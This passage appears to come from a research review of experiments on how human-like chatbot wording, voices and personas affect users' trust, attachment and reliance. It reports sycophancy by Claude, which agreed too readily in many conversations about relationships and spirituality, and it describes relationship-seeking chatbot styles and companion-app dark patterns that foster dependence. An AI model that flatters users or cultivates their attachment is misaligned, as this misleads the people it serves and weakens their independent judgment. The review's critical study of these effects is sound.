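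The experiment detected no effect on trust, but that doesn't disprove the causal account either. If perceived human-likeness caused trust at those rates, the friendly style would have raised trust in competence by 0.29 × 0.22, or about 0.06 points, and trust in goodwill by about 0.12. The experiment had roughly a 25 percent chance of detecting the first effect and a little over a 40 percent chance of detecting the second. A much larger experiment could settle the question, but effects this small would matter less to most users.

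The researchers also asked participants how much they knew about finance. Among people who rated their knowledge low, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.25 more points of trust in the adviser's competence, compared with 0.17 among people who rated it high. The associated reduction in perceived risk was also larger for the less knowledgeable group, at 0.093 points against 0.060. (The paper's abstract describes this indirect effect as positive for knowledgeable people, but the results section reports it as negative for both groups.)

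If the link is causal, a human-like adviser is most reassuring to the people least able to spot bad advice. But the difference is small, and self-rated knowledge may partly reflect confidence. A better test would measure knowledge with a short finance quiz and include some clearly wrong recommendations.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, told Google's Gemini 2.0 to show two traits at once, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The traits were warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for another 57. Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations, then rated it on seven-point scales.

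Warmth made the chatbot seem more human and competence made it more trusted:

| Change from minimal to maximal | Perceived human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Most of each increase came between minimal and medium. The step from medium to maximal was significant only for competence and trust, and was small even for those (0.34 points). For warmth, the levelling off seems real, because participants rated the maximal version more than a point warmer than the medium one. For cognitive empathy, they saw no significant difference between medium and maximal, so the stronger instruction may not have changed the replies enough for participants to notice. Longer studies can better establish the shape of such curves.

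People ought to trust a chatbot more if it gives more capable answers, so the large effect of competence on trust isn't evidence of harm. The experiment didn't measure whether people trusted the chatbot too much. The traits were also hard to separate. Raising competence from minimal to medium made the chatbot seem 1.1 points warmer, perhaps because a poor answer also comes across as uncaring.

Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and competence, or between the two kinds of empathy, for either human-likeness or trust. Because each participant rated every combination, the study was more precise than its size suggests. But its published standard errors imply that an estimate of a simple interaction between minimal and maximal levels would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points for warmth and competence, and about 0.6 for the two kinds of empathy. The margin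 for empathy is larger than any effect of empathy in the table. The results rule out very large interactions, but the two kinds of empathy could still reinforce or offset each other considerably.

In the discussion section, the researchers report that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their results don't support this. It is a claim about an interaction, and the test for that interaction was not significant (p = 0.154). They did find one significant interaction, in ratings of whether the chatbot shared the user's feelings. Medium cognitive empathy raised those ratings by 0.74 points when affective empathy was minimal, but had no significant effect at higher levels of affective empathy. This would suggest that one kind of empathy can substitute for the other. However, maximal cognitive empathy did not have the same effect, and getting one such result by chance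 in about 20 tests would not be very surprising.

The abstract and the results also differ on the effect of conversation topic. Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to talk about biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. The abstract says that personal topics "amplified these effects", but in the results, topic explained little, and no two of the four topics differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers grouped the topics into personal and factual, participants who discussed personal topics found the chatbot more human than those who discussed factual ones, by 0.77 points in the warmth and competence group and 0.68 in the empathy group, but trust did not differ.

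In the model at the start of this section, the higher average on personal topics is b2, the effect of topic. Amplification would be b3, a larger effect of warmth when the topic is personal, which the separate analysis of topic does not report. The distinction matters to someone designing a relationship adviser. If personal topics amplify the effect of warmth, making the chatbot less warm would reduce its human-likeness more than it would in a history tutor, rather than by the same amount.

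### Comforting a chatbot that made mistakes

Akbulut and colleagues' list of harms includes users feeling responsible for a system's well-being. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, studied something similar, though mainly for its benefits. They had 244 people label 20 images together with a chatbot, which gave the right label for the first 12 and the wrong one for the last eight. The chatbot then apologized and blamed its working conditions, including dust, poor cooling and long hours.

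The researchers varied three features of the chatbot. It was either "Jamie", with a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or stated the facts, and it either used emojis or didn't. This made eight groups of 30 or 31 people. The researchers scored from 1 to 9 how much emotional support participants offered in their messages, and asked how willing they were to help the chatbot with its work.

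Each feature led people to offer more emotional support. Only the emotional wording made them significantly more willing to help, with an average of 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.76. Everyone knew they were dealing with an AI. One participant, whose chatbot had used emojis but no emotional wording, wrote, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it."

Li and colleagues suggest that the three features together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and that their influence may grow rapidly past a "tipping point". Their evidence is a three-way interaction that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Whether the combined effect exceeds the sum depends on the scale. The researchers analysed logarithms of the support scores because the spread of scores differed between groups. The table shows the figures on the log scale and converted back to the original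 scale.

| Chatbot's features | Support, logarithmic scale | Support, original scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Human identity only | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Emotional wording only | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Emojis only | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| All three, if the separate effects add up | 0.67 | 3.8 |
| All three, as observed | 0.64 | 4.4 |

The combination of all three features falls slightly short of the sum on the scale that Li and colleagues analysed, but exceeds it on the original scale. The converted figures are geometric means, which are a little lower than ordinary averages. The interaction came close to significance because every pair of features scored below what addition predicts, while all three together scored close to the prediction. Human identity and emojis together, for example, scored 0.39, no more than emojis alone.

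That is weak support for a tipping point. The group with all three features did not differ significantly from the group with emotional wording and emojis. A three-way interaction also has twice the standard error of a two-way one, so an experiment with 244 people could reliably detect only a very large interaction. The nearly significant result is a reason to repeat the experiment with many more people and a scale chosen beforehand.

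Ratings of how much the chatbot seemed to have a mind show a different pattern. With no human-like features, it scored 1.98 out of 7. If the three features' separate effects simply added up, the chatbot with all three would have scored 5.32, but it scored 4.25. The groups were too small to establish this shortfall firmly. If it is real, impressions of a mind can level off while people keep offering more comfort, so a researcher who measured only those impressions would underestimate the effect on behaviour.

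### Cues that compensate or disappoint

*Humanizing chatbots* (Go and Sundar, 2019), which predates the current generation of chatbots, suggests two reasons why effects might not add up. Responsive conversation made up for the lack of a human-looking picture, and telling people that they were talking to a human made them expect a more responsive conversation.

Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown* describes an experiment in which 141 people were asked to shop for a camera in an online store and use its chat window. The researchers varied whether a message announced a person or a chatbot, whether the agent had a human picture or just a speech bubble, and whether its replies repeated part of what the customer had written. A person wrote the replies in every version. When the replies were unresponsive, an agent with a human picture disappointed people,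 and they reacted better to an agent without one.

If responsive replies compensate for a missing picture, they matter most when there is no picture, and b3 is negative. If a picture raises expectations, responsive replies matter most when there is one, because people are disappointed without them, and b3 is positive. If both effects occur, b3 could be close to zero, so researchers should publish the average for each version as well as the test for an interaction.

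The experiment had about 18 people per version, far too few to measure interactions precisely. It measured impressions of the agent but did not test whether customers took bad advice. Current chatbots nearly always respond to what the user wrote, so the contrast with an unresponsive agent matters less than it did. A similar mismatch can still occur when a warm persona gives a curt or useless answer. One possible example is Reani and colleagues' version with a photo, a name and a machine-like style, which seemed no more human than the plain one.

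Removing expressions one at a time could mislead testers if one expression compensates for the loss of another. Suppose 10 percent of people follow wrong advice in plain text, and 20 percent do if it contains "I understand", "I care about you" or both. A developer who starts with both phrases and deletes either one will see no change. Each phrase will therefore look harmless, although deleting both would halve the number of people who follow the wrong advice.

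## Testing how the context of use changes the harm

The phrase "I'm here for you" is probably harmless at the end of a coding session. It may do more harm in a conversation with someone whose marriage has just ended, and after a question about chest pain it could reassure a user who should be calling an ambulance. An experiment in one of these settings is therefore a poor guide to the phrase's effect in the others. The maker of a companion app can guess which kind of conversation to expect, but the developer of a general-purpose system can't, because users choose the subject and may change it halfway through.

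### The parts of context

"Context" covers several things that could each change an expression's effect. Researchers can vary some of them more easily than others.

| Part of context | Conditions to compare | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fixing a program; talking over a quarrel | Assign at random |
| Stakes | A mild cold; chest pain | Assign at random |
| The user's present state | Calm; angry | Induce with a scenario |
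| The user's lasting vulnerability | Many friends; few friends | Measure, and recruit enough of both |
| Culture | Brazil; Japan | Recruit in both places |
| The system's persona | An unnamed assistant; "Alex" | Assign at random |
| What the user already assumes | "What would each side say?"; "Was I wrong?" | Assign the wording of the question |

In each context, some participants get the plain version of a reply and others get the human-like one. With two contexts, the researcher then compares two differences:

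change due to context = (human-like − plain, medical question) − (human-like − plain, coding question)

The effect of context on an expression's harm is the interaction b3 from the previous section, with a context in place of the second expression. Detecting it takes as many participants as detecting an interaction between two expressions.

Researchers can't randomly assign traits such as nationality or loneliness. Suppose a study randomly assigns wording and finds that "I care about you" makes lonely people follow more wrong advice but has no effect on others. The phrase caused the change among lonely people, but loneliness may not be why they responded, since they might also be younger or use chatbots more. Reani and colleagues' comparison of people with more and less financial knowledge has this weakness. Conversation topics, however, can be assigned at random, as Kadambi and colleagues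 did, and a four-week trial compared emotional with political conversations.

*Humanizing Machines* suggests matching cues to settings, such as empathy for emotional support and simple admissions of error or uncertainty for productivity tasks. These are useful hypotheses about what works well, but a cue that works well can still do harm. For example, an empathetic phrase that makes a companion app more comforting may also make the app harder to stop using.

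### Angry customers

Customer service provides one of the clearest cases of context changing an effect. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues asked 201 people to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. To make half of them angry, the story also included a late delivery and a frustrating call to customer service. Everyone then dealt with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a picture and used "I", and rated the service from one to five stars. A separate experiment used a sad story instead.

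| Customer's state | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 | +0.28 (not significant) |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 | −0.49 |
| Sad (separate experiment) | 1.90 | 2.53 | +0.63 |

Anger changed the effect of human-likeness by −0.77 stars, the difference between the first two rows. A company that tested Jamie only with calm or sad customers would have expected human-likeness to help, or at least do no harm.

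The researchers attribute the effect to disappointed expectations. In another experiment, people expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot before the conversation (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7) but rated the two chatbots' performance about equally afterwards. Angry customers were then less willing to buy from the company if they had dealt with Jamie. This effect disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem or warned people in advance not to expect too much. However, the experiment did not establish that expectations mattered more to angry customers than to calm ones, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

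These chatbots followed scripts and offered drop-down menus, so a current assistant might fare better because it is more useful. The harm was to the company, and judging a human-like chatbot more harshly when it fails might even protect the customer. The picture may also have mattered more than the words. When Crolic and colleagues removed the picture but kept the name and the "I", angry customers' opinion of the company was between those for the other two versions and did not differ significantly from either.

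### The same chatbot in different countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues provide the broadest experimental evidence on culture. In their first study, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, mostly about everyday topics such as food. Two hundred were from the United States, and 100 were from each of Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil.

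Participants in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.29 out of 5 on average, and those in the other six countries rated it 3.98. This 0.69-point gap is larger than the 0.386 points that the most human-like redesign added in the second study. Some of the gap may reflect how people in different countries use rating scales. The researchers also grouped the countries this way only after seeing the scores.

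The second study randomized the chatbot's design, with about 100 people per version in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil). People in the United States, Germany and Brazil found the most human-like version significantly more human than the plainest one. The difference was not significant in Egypt, India and Japan, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as reliable across all six countries.

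Engagement and trust differed most between Brazil and Japan. Human-like design made Brazilian participants write more. They also said they trusted the chatbot more, and they were more willing to use it again and more likely to see it as a friend. When the chatbot had a human name and an informal manner but no added warmth, Japanese participants were less willing to use it again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting of it.

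The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more alert to inauthenticity in machines. A simpler possibility is that the informal tone seemed rude, because Japanese marks politeness in its grammar. If so, a version with the same name but a more polite style should do better.

The differences in trust are in what people reported. In the trust game, the points that participants sent to the chatbot were tripled, and it determined how many to return. Participants knew that its goal was to maximize its own points, so the game tested whether they would gamble on a selfish partner, which is quite different from following a chatbot's advice about a medicine.

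The national results are also imprecise. With 100 people per version, the study could reliably detect an effect within one country only if it was about d = 0.40 or larger, and a difference between two countries' effects only if it was about 0.56 or larger. The study also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. That makes 108 comparisons, and about five would reach significance by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and draw no firm conclusions about any one country. Their results are a good reason not to assume that an effect found in the United States holds elsewhere, but a developer considering a plainer chatbot for Japan should first repeat the experiment there with more people.

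### Questions that already treat the system as a person

Sometimes users themselves introduce the assumption that the system is human-like. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra describe a man who quarrels with his sister-in-law over wearing a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. They argue that by asking, he assumes the system can make moral judgments. Such judgments depend on values people form over a lifetime of living with others, so he is treating the system as human, even if he doesn't consciously think of it that way.

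They put 690 questions of this kind to GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama. No model refused to judge or corrected the assumption. Gemini gave an explicit verdict about 65 percent of the time, while the other three more often discussed the situation without giving one. The models also seemed human in different ways. Gemini used the first person in 84 percent of replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12 percent, but GPT-4.1 Mini had the most human-like tone by the HumT score.

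The weakest part of the argument is the claim that asking a system for a judgment presupposes that it can judge. People ask a weather app whether they need an umbrella without crediting it with judgment, and someone who asks "Was I wrong?" may only want to know what most people would think. Ayad and Mitra acknowledge that the rules of human conversation may not apply to machines. They also count any reply that engages with the question, even one that takes no side, as reinforcing the assumption.

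Because every question asked for a judgment, the study can't show that the user's assumption changed the replies. Researchers could test this by submitting each quarrel twice, once with "Was I wrong?" and once with "What would each side say?" They could then show the replies to users to see whether a verdict does more harm than a discussion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest it might, since approval made people feel more in the right regardless of tone.

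Context can also change how often a system is sycophantic, such as by agreeing too readily with the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations seeking guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Users objected to Claude's answers more often when discussing relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users objected, compared with 9 percent where they didn't. Another Claude model labelled the conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

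An expression may therefore look more harmful in conversations about relationships because people are more easily swayed there, or because the replies around it are worse. Keeping the replies equally accurate and critical across contexts would separate these explanations.

### Children and other vulnerable users

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two conversations to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In both, a chatbot advised a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In the "relational" version, the chatbot's lines included "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the "transparent" version, it said that AI has no feelings and wrote in a more informational style.

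Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67 percent of adolescents and 53 percent of parents preferred the relational chatbot. Adolescents also felt emotionally closer to it than to the other chatbot (3.62 versus 2.83 out of 5) and trusted it somewhat more (3.95 versus 3.64).

Parents of the adolescents who preferred the human-like chatbot reported worse family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent one. The adolescents who preferred the human-like chatbot also reported more anxiety, by 6.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. This estimate is rough because only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in symptoms of depression.

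This is useful evidence about who finds the relational style attractive, but the study did not test whether it does those adolescents more harm. The adolescents only read somebody else's conversation and never used the chatbot. An anxious child may also prefer a warm reply because it helps. The two conversations also differed in content. The student's lines were gloomier in the relational one ("Today was awful" instead of "Today wasn't good"), and only the transparent chatbot suggested that the group might have overlooked the ideas by accident. Kim and colleagues report that adolescents found the two equally helpful, but the average gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust, which they do count as a real difference.

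A stronger study would recruit anxious and less anxious adolescents in equal numbers, randomly assign each participant to one style, and record whether they later took a problem to a parent or friend. It would need close supervision and a way to stop early.

There is even less evidence about other vulnerable groups. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warmth training added the most errors when users sounded sad, but they tested models, not people. Anthropic found users who had turned to Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional. This is a different kind of vulnerability, which participants in an online experiment may seldom share. Someone who has no doctor to ask about a dose may have only the chatbot's tone to judge its answer by.

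### How much use is emotional or personal

Researchers also need to know how common each context is to judge which ones matter most. Emotional use looks rare in developers' figures. Euronews (2025) reported that just under 2 percent of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Anthropic had earlier classed 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude as affective, and fewer than 0.5 percent as companionship or role-play.

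Newer figures cover the broader category of personal guidance. Anthropic's study of guidance found that about 6 percent of conversations from March and April 2026 asked what the user should do in their personal life. Of these, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance. *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (Axios, 2026) describes a steady fall in the share of work messages on ChatGPT's consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 practical advice was the largest category at 28.1 percent of requests, ahead of writing at 21 percent, while coding help had fallen to 4.6 percent.

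Surveys give higher numbers because they count people rather than messages. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10 percent of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4 percent for companionship and 20 percent for medical advice. Both kinds of figure can be right. If one user in ten seeks emotional support, and does so in one message out of ten, only 1 percent of all messages will be requests for emotional support.

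How a survey defines a type of use matters just as much. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27 percent of US adults use systems such as ChatGPT and Claude for social, emotional and personal purposes. But its list of these purposes includes amusing oneself, which few people would call a risk.

The reasons users give for using a chatbot can also mislead. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, 11.8 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". The gap may be smaller for an assistant without invented characters, but an experimenter who recruits "productivity users" should still check what those users talk about with the chatbot.

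### Choosing which contexts to test

Researchers can't test every situation, so the ones they choose have to represent the rest. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality during informational, emotional and appraisal tasks, and found that their preferences varied with the task. But each kind of task had only one scenario. The emotional one was about a nightmare featuring a giant talking sandwich, and the informational one was about a deadline that left the user anxious and sleepless. We therefore can't tell whether people wanted a different personality for emotional support in general or only for that scenario.

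Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an expression's effect varies from context to context with a standard deviation of τ. If a researcher draws k contexts at random and divides N people equally among them, half with the expression and half without, then:

standard error of the average effect = √(τ²/k + 4σ²/N)

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With σ = 1, τ = 0.2 and 1,600 people, two contexts give a standard error of 0.15. Recruiting ten times as many people reduces it only to 0.14. Using 20 contexts with the original sample size of 1,600 reduces it to 0.07, because the average then depends less on which contexts happened to be in the study.

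Combining topics and relationships in a grid is a practical way to get varied test questions. Ayad and Mitra paired 23 kinds of moral dilemma with ten relationships, such as partner and coworker, and had a model write three questions for each pair. Two people checked 100 of the 690 questions and found that 85 met all the criteria. The range of topics is narrow, though, because Ayad and Mitra left out violence, crime and other safety risks and chose dilemmas that divide opinion. Their results therefore may not apply to a user who describes an abusive partner.

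Usage data can show what a grid leaves out. For example, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes messages from individual ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026. It excludes accounts that organizations manage, so researchers studying office use would need another source. Topic categories also don't record whether the user was angry, alone or fifteen years old.

Sampling purely by frequency would miss rare but dangerous situations. If 1 percent of conversations concern doses of medicine, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 percent chance of including none. It is better to divide the conversations into groups by task and stakes, draw several from each group, and then weight the results by how common the group is:

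average effect = sum of (share of use × effect in that group)

Researchers still need to report the effect in each context separately. Suppose an expression makes people 1 percentage point more likely to follow wrong advice in everyday conversations, which are 95 percent of use, and 15 points more likely in high-stakes conversations, which are the other 5 percent. The average effect is 1.7 points, and a developer who saw only that figure would miss the much larger effect in high-stakes conversations.

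The researcher can also set aside a few contexts, use the results from the others to predict the expression's effect in those few, and then test the predictions by experiment. If the predictions fail, the results shouldn't be applied to untested contexts.

### Companion apps or general-purpose systems

Some people would put most of this effort into companion apps, where the danger is easier to see. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five popular companion apps, found many dark patterns (interface designs that steer users against their own interests), along with game-like features and erotic content. It cites a count of 337 such apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. The makers of these apps sell a relationship, so the users who read a phrase like "I'll miss you" came looking for one.

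The argument that general-purpose systems do more harm than companion apps rests on how many people use them. ChatGPT's users send over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so even a share just under 2 percent means nearly 50 million social or emotional messages daily. Nobody knows the real rates of harm, but an invented example shows how a lower rate can harm more people. If companion apps had 20 million users and seriously harmed 2 percent of them, they would harm 400,000 people. If a billion people used general-purpose systems, a tenth of them for emotional support, and 0.5 percent of that tenth were seriously harmed, that would be 500,000 people.

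People also use the two kinds of product for some of the same purposes. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. These were heavy users, so the study can't show how common this overlap is, but *Large Language Lovers* (2026) also describes general-purpose chatbots as gaining popularity for companionship.

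The risk per user is probably higher in companion apps, but general-purpose systems need testing too. Results from the apps don't transfer easily to them, because phrases in the apps appear alongside names, pictures and rewards. It makes more sense to group people by what they are doing than by which product they use. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about her divorce every night belongs in the same sample as someone who does so with Replika, while a Replika user who wants help with a cover letter belongs with people using AI for office work.

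## Following users for weeks

Someone who talks to ChatGPT about her divorce every night may respond differently to "I'm here for you" on the twentieth night than on the first. She may have got used to the phrase, which psychologists call habituation. She may also have grown attached to the chatbot, or stopped ringing the friends she used to confide in. Nearly all the experiments described so far lasted one session, so they couldn't have detected these changes.

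Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a machine he enjoys less and less. A user's rating after one conversation mostly measures liking. Researchers have to keep asking the same people to find out whether wanting outlasts liking.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. In both groups, the researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, whether the conversations covered personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot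 had a record of earlier conversations.

### Setting the intensity with a steering vector

By "relationship-seeking", Kirk and colleagues mean a mixture of humour, displays of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. To vary the strength of this mixture in measured steps, they altered the model's internal calculations instead of giving it written instructions:

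1. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces each word.
2. The researchers had three models write conversations in which each user message had two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. This gave them about 16,000 pairs.
3. They then trained a further list of numbers, the steering vector, to add to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Adding the vector had to make the relationship-seeking replies more probable, and subtracting it had to make the relationship-avoiding ones more probable.
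4. During the trial, they multiplied the vector by a number λ (lambda) before adding it:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1, the researchers add the whole vector, which makes the chatbot its warmest and most sociable. At λ = −1, they subtract the vector, which makes the chatbot cold and formal, and at 0 they leave the model unchanged. They also use −0.5 and +0.5.

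For each pair of replies, the training in step 3 tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( d × β × [Δ(seeking reply) − Δ(avoiding reply)] )

Here Δ is the logarithm of how many times more probable a reply becomes when the vector is applied. The value of d is chosen at random and is +1 when the vector is added and −1 when it is subtracted. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β, set at 0.1, limits how far the steered model departs from the original. The loss falls if the vector favours the seeking reply when d is +1, or the avoiding reply when d is −1.

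In a calibration study, 297 people's ratings of the chatbot's relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while its replies stayed coherent. Steering also kept participants in their randomly assigned condition. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through ("talk to me like we're close friends"), models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

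### Liking faded and wanting did not

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared the two relationship-seeking settings (+0.5 and +1) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1), using ratings from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. About half of that drop came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and half from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older three-week study of 118 people that found a similar decline in attraction to a chatbot called Mitsuku.

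Attachment, by contrast, grew over the weeks. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of separation distress. Ratings were 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They rose by about two points a week in all conditions, and slightly faster in the relationship-seeking ones. By the end, people who had used those versions also scored 5.83 points higher on how much they expected to seek AI companionship in future. Over the same period, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

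The researchers interpret this as wanting becoming separate from liking. The evidence that relationship-seeking increased attachment is strong, because participants were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot. The evidence that attachment grew week by week is weaker. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the attachment may have been present throughout and become apparent only then. Some of the distress may also have been about the end of a paid study that 93 percent of participants said they enjoyed.

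For 23 percent of participants, liking fell over the month while separation distress rose, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. If the conversations are also emotional, they estimate one more for every 11 people, or about 9 points. But the classification depends only on whether each person's trends go up or down, however slightly, so it falls far short of a diagnosis.

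The researchers also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. If 44 percent said goodbye after a month, that implies about 28 percent did after one session, so the share itself did not double. The researchers also did not randomly assign participants to the studies.

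On average, people said goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions no more often than to the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16 percent of those who did felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other settings. A goodbye may therefore reflect attachment, courtesy, or a wish to finally get some warmth.

### Moderate doses had the largest effects

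With five settings, Kirk and colleagues could plot dose-response curves, which show how an outcome changes as the intensity of a feature rises. They fitted curves of this form:

outcome = b0 + b1λ + b2λ² + b3λ³

For engagement and attachment, b1 was positive and the other two coefficients of λ were negative, so the curve rises and then falls. Of the settings tested, +0.5 produced the most engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship. People liked the +1 version less and were less attached to it. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at robots that look almost human. The true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the researchers tested only +0.5 in that range.

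A curve of this shape makes two-version experiments risky. Suppose separation distress averaged 40 at λ = 0, 46 at +0.5 and 41 at +1. A study that compared only 0 with +1 would find almost no effect. A developer who then toned down an effusive chatbot from +1 to +0.5, hoping to make it safer, would increase users' distress.

Commercial systems also seem to be moving toward the middle of the range. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28. GPT-4.1 was the only judge, so current systems' position on the curve is uncertain.

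### Topic mattered as much as style

Because chance also decided the topic, the trial can compare the effect of a warmer style with the effect of talking about personal matters.

| Outcome (0–100) | Relationship-seeking style, compared with avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Helpful | No significant effect | −4.34 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
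| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 |

Style had more influence on how people saw the chatbot, and topic had more influence on reliance and disclosure. The gap in reliance between topics widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Reliance here means wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and using its advice or information. People who spent the month debating government policy had less occasion to do either, which probably explains part of the 8.61-point gap. The measure also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so it doesn't measure over-reliance.

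A month with a relationship-seeking version made participants 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious and can feel, though most still thought AI was not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing it takes repeated exposure. But they questioned the month-long group on its last day and the single-session group a month after the session, so any effect of the single session could have worn off by then.

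The chatbot's style had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The researchers used standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact, and combined the answers into an emotional score and a social score. The 95 percent interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect over a month. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.53 points, but the benefit shrank over the month.

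Emotional conversations left people in slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. The researchers therefore suspect that emotional conversations take time from something more beneficial and do no direct damage. The comparison with one-session participants is not randomized, and its figures need checking because the reported gain from politics is 0.09, while the midpoint of its interval (0.08 to 0.25) is 0.165.

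### Text and voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, run at MIT with OpenAI, in which the most human-sounding version of ChatGPT did not do the most harm. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each of the nine groups combined one format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice) with one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

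People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. The differences in dependence were about 0.1 points or less on a five-point scale, and most people started near the bottom. The text chatbot also had the warmest wording, with empathy in about 47 percent of its messages, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. A human voice and human-like wording may therefore have different effects, but this trial can't separate them because both changed at once.

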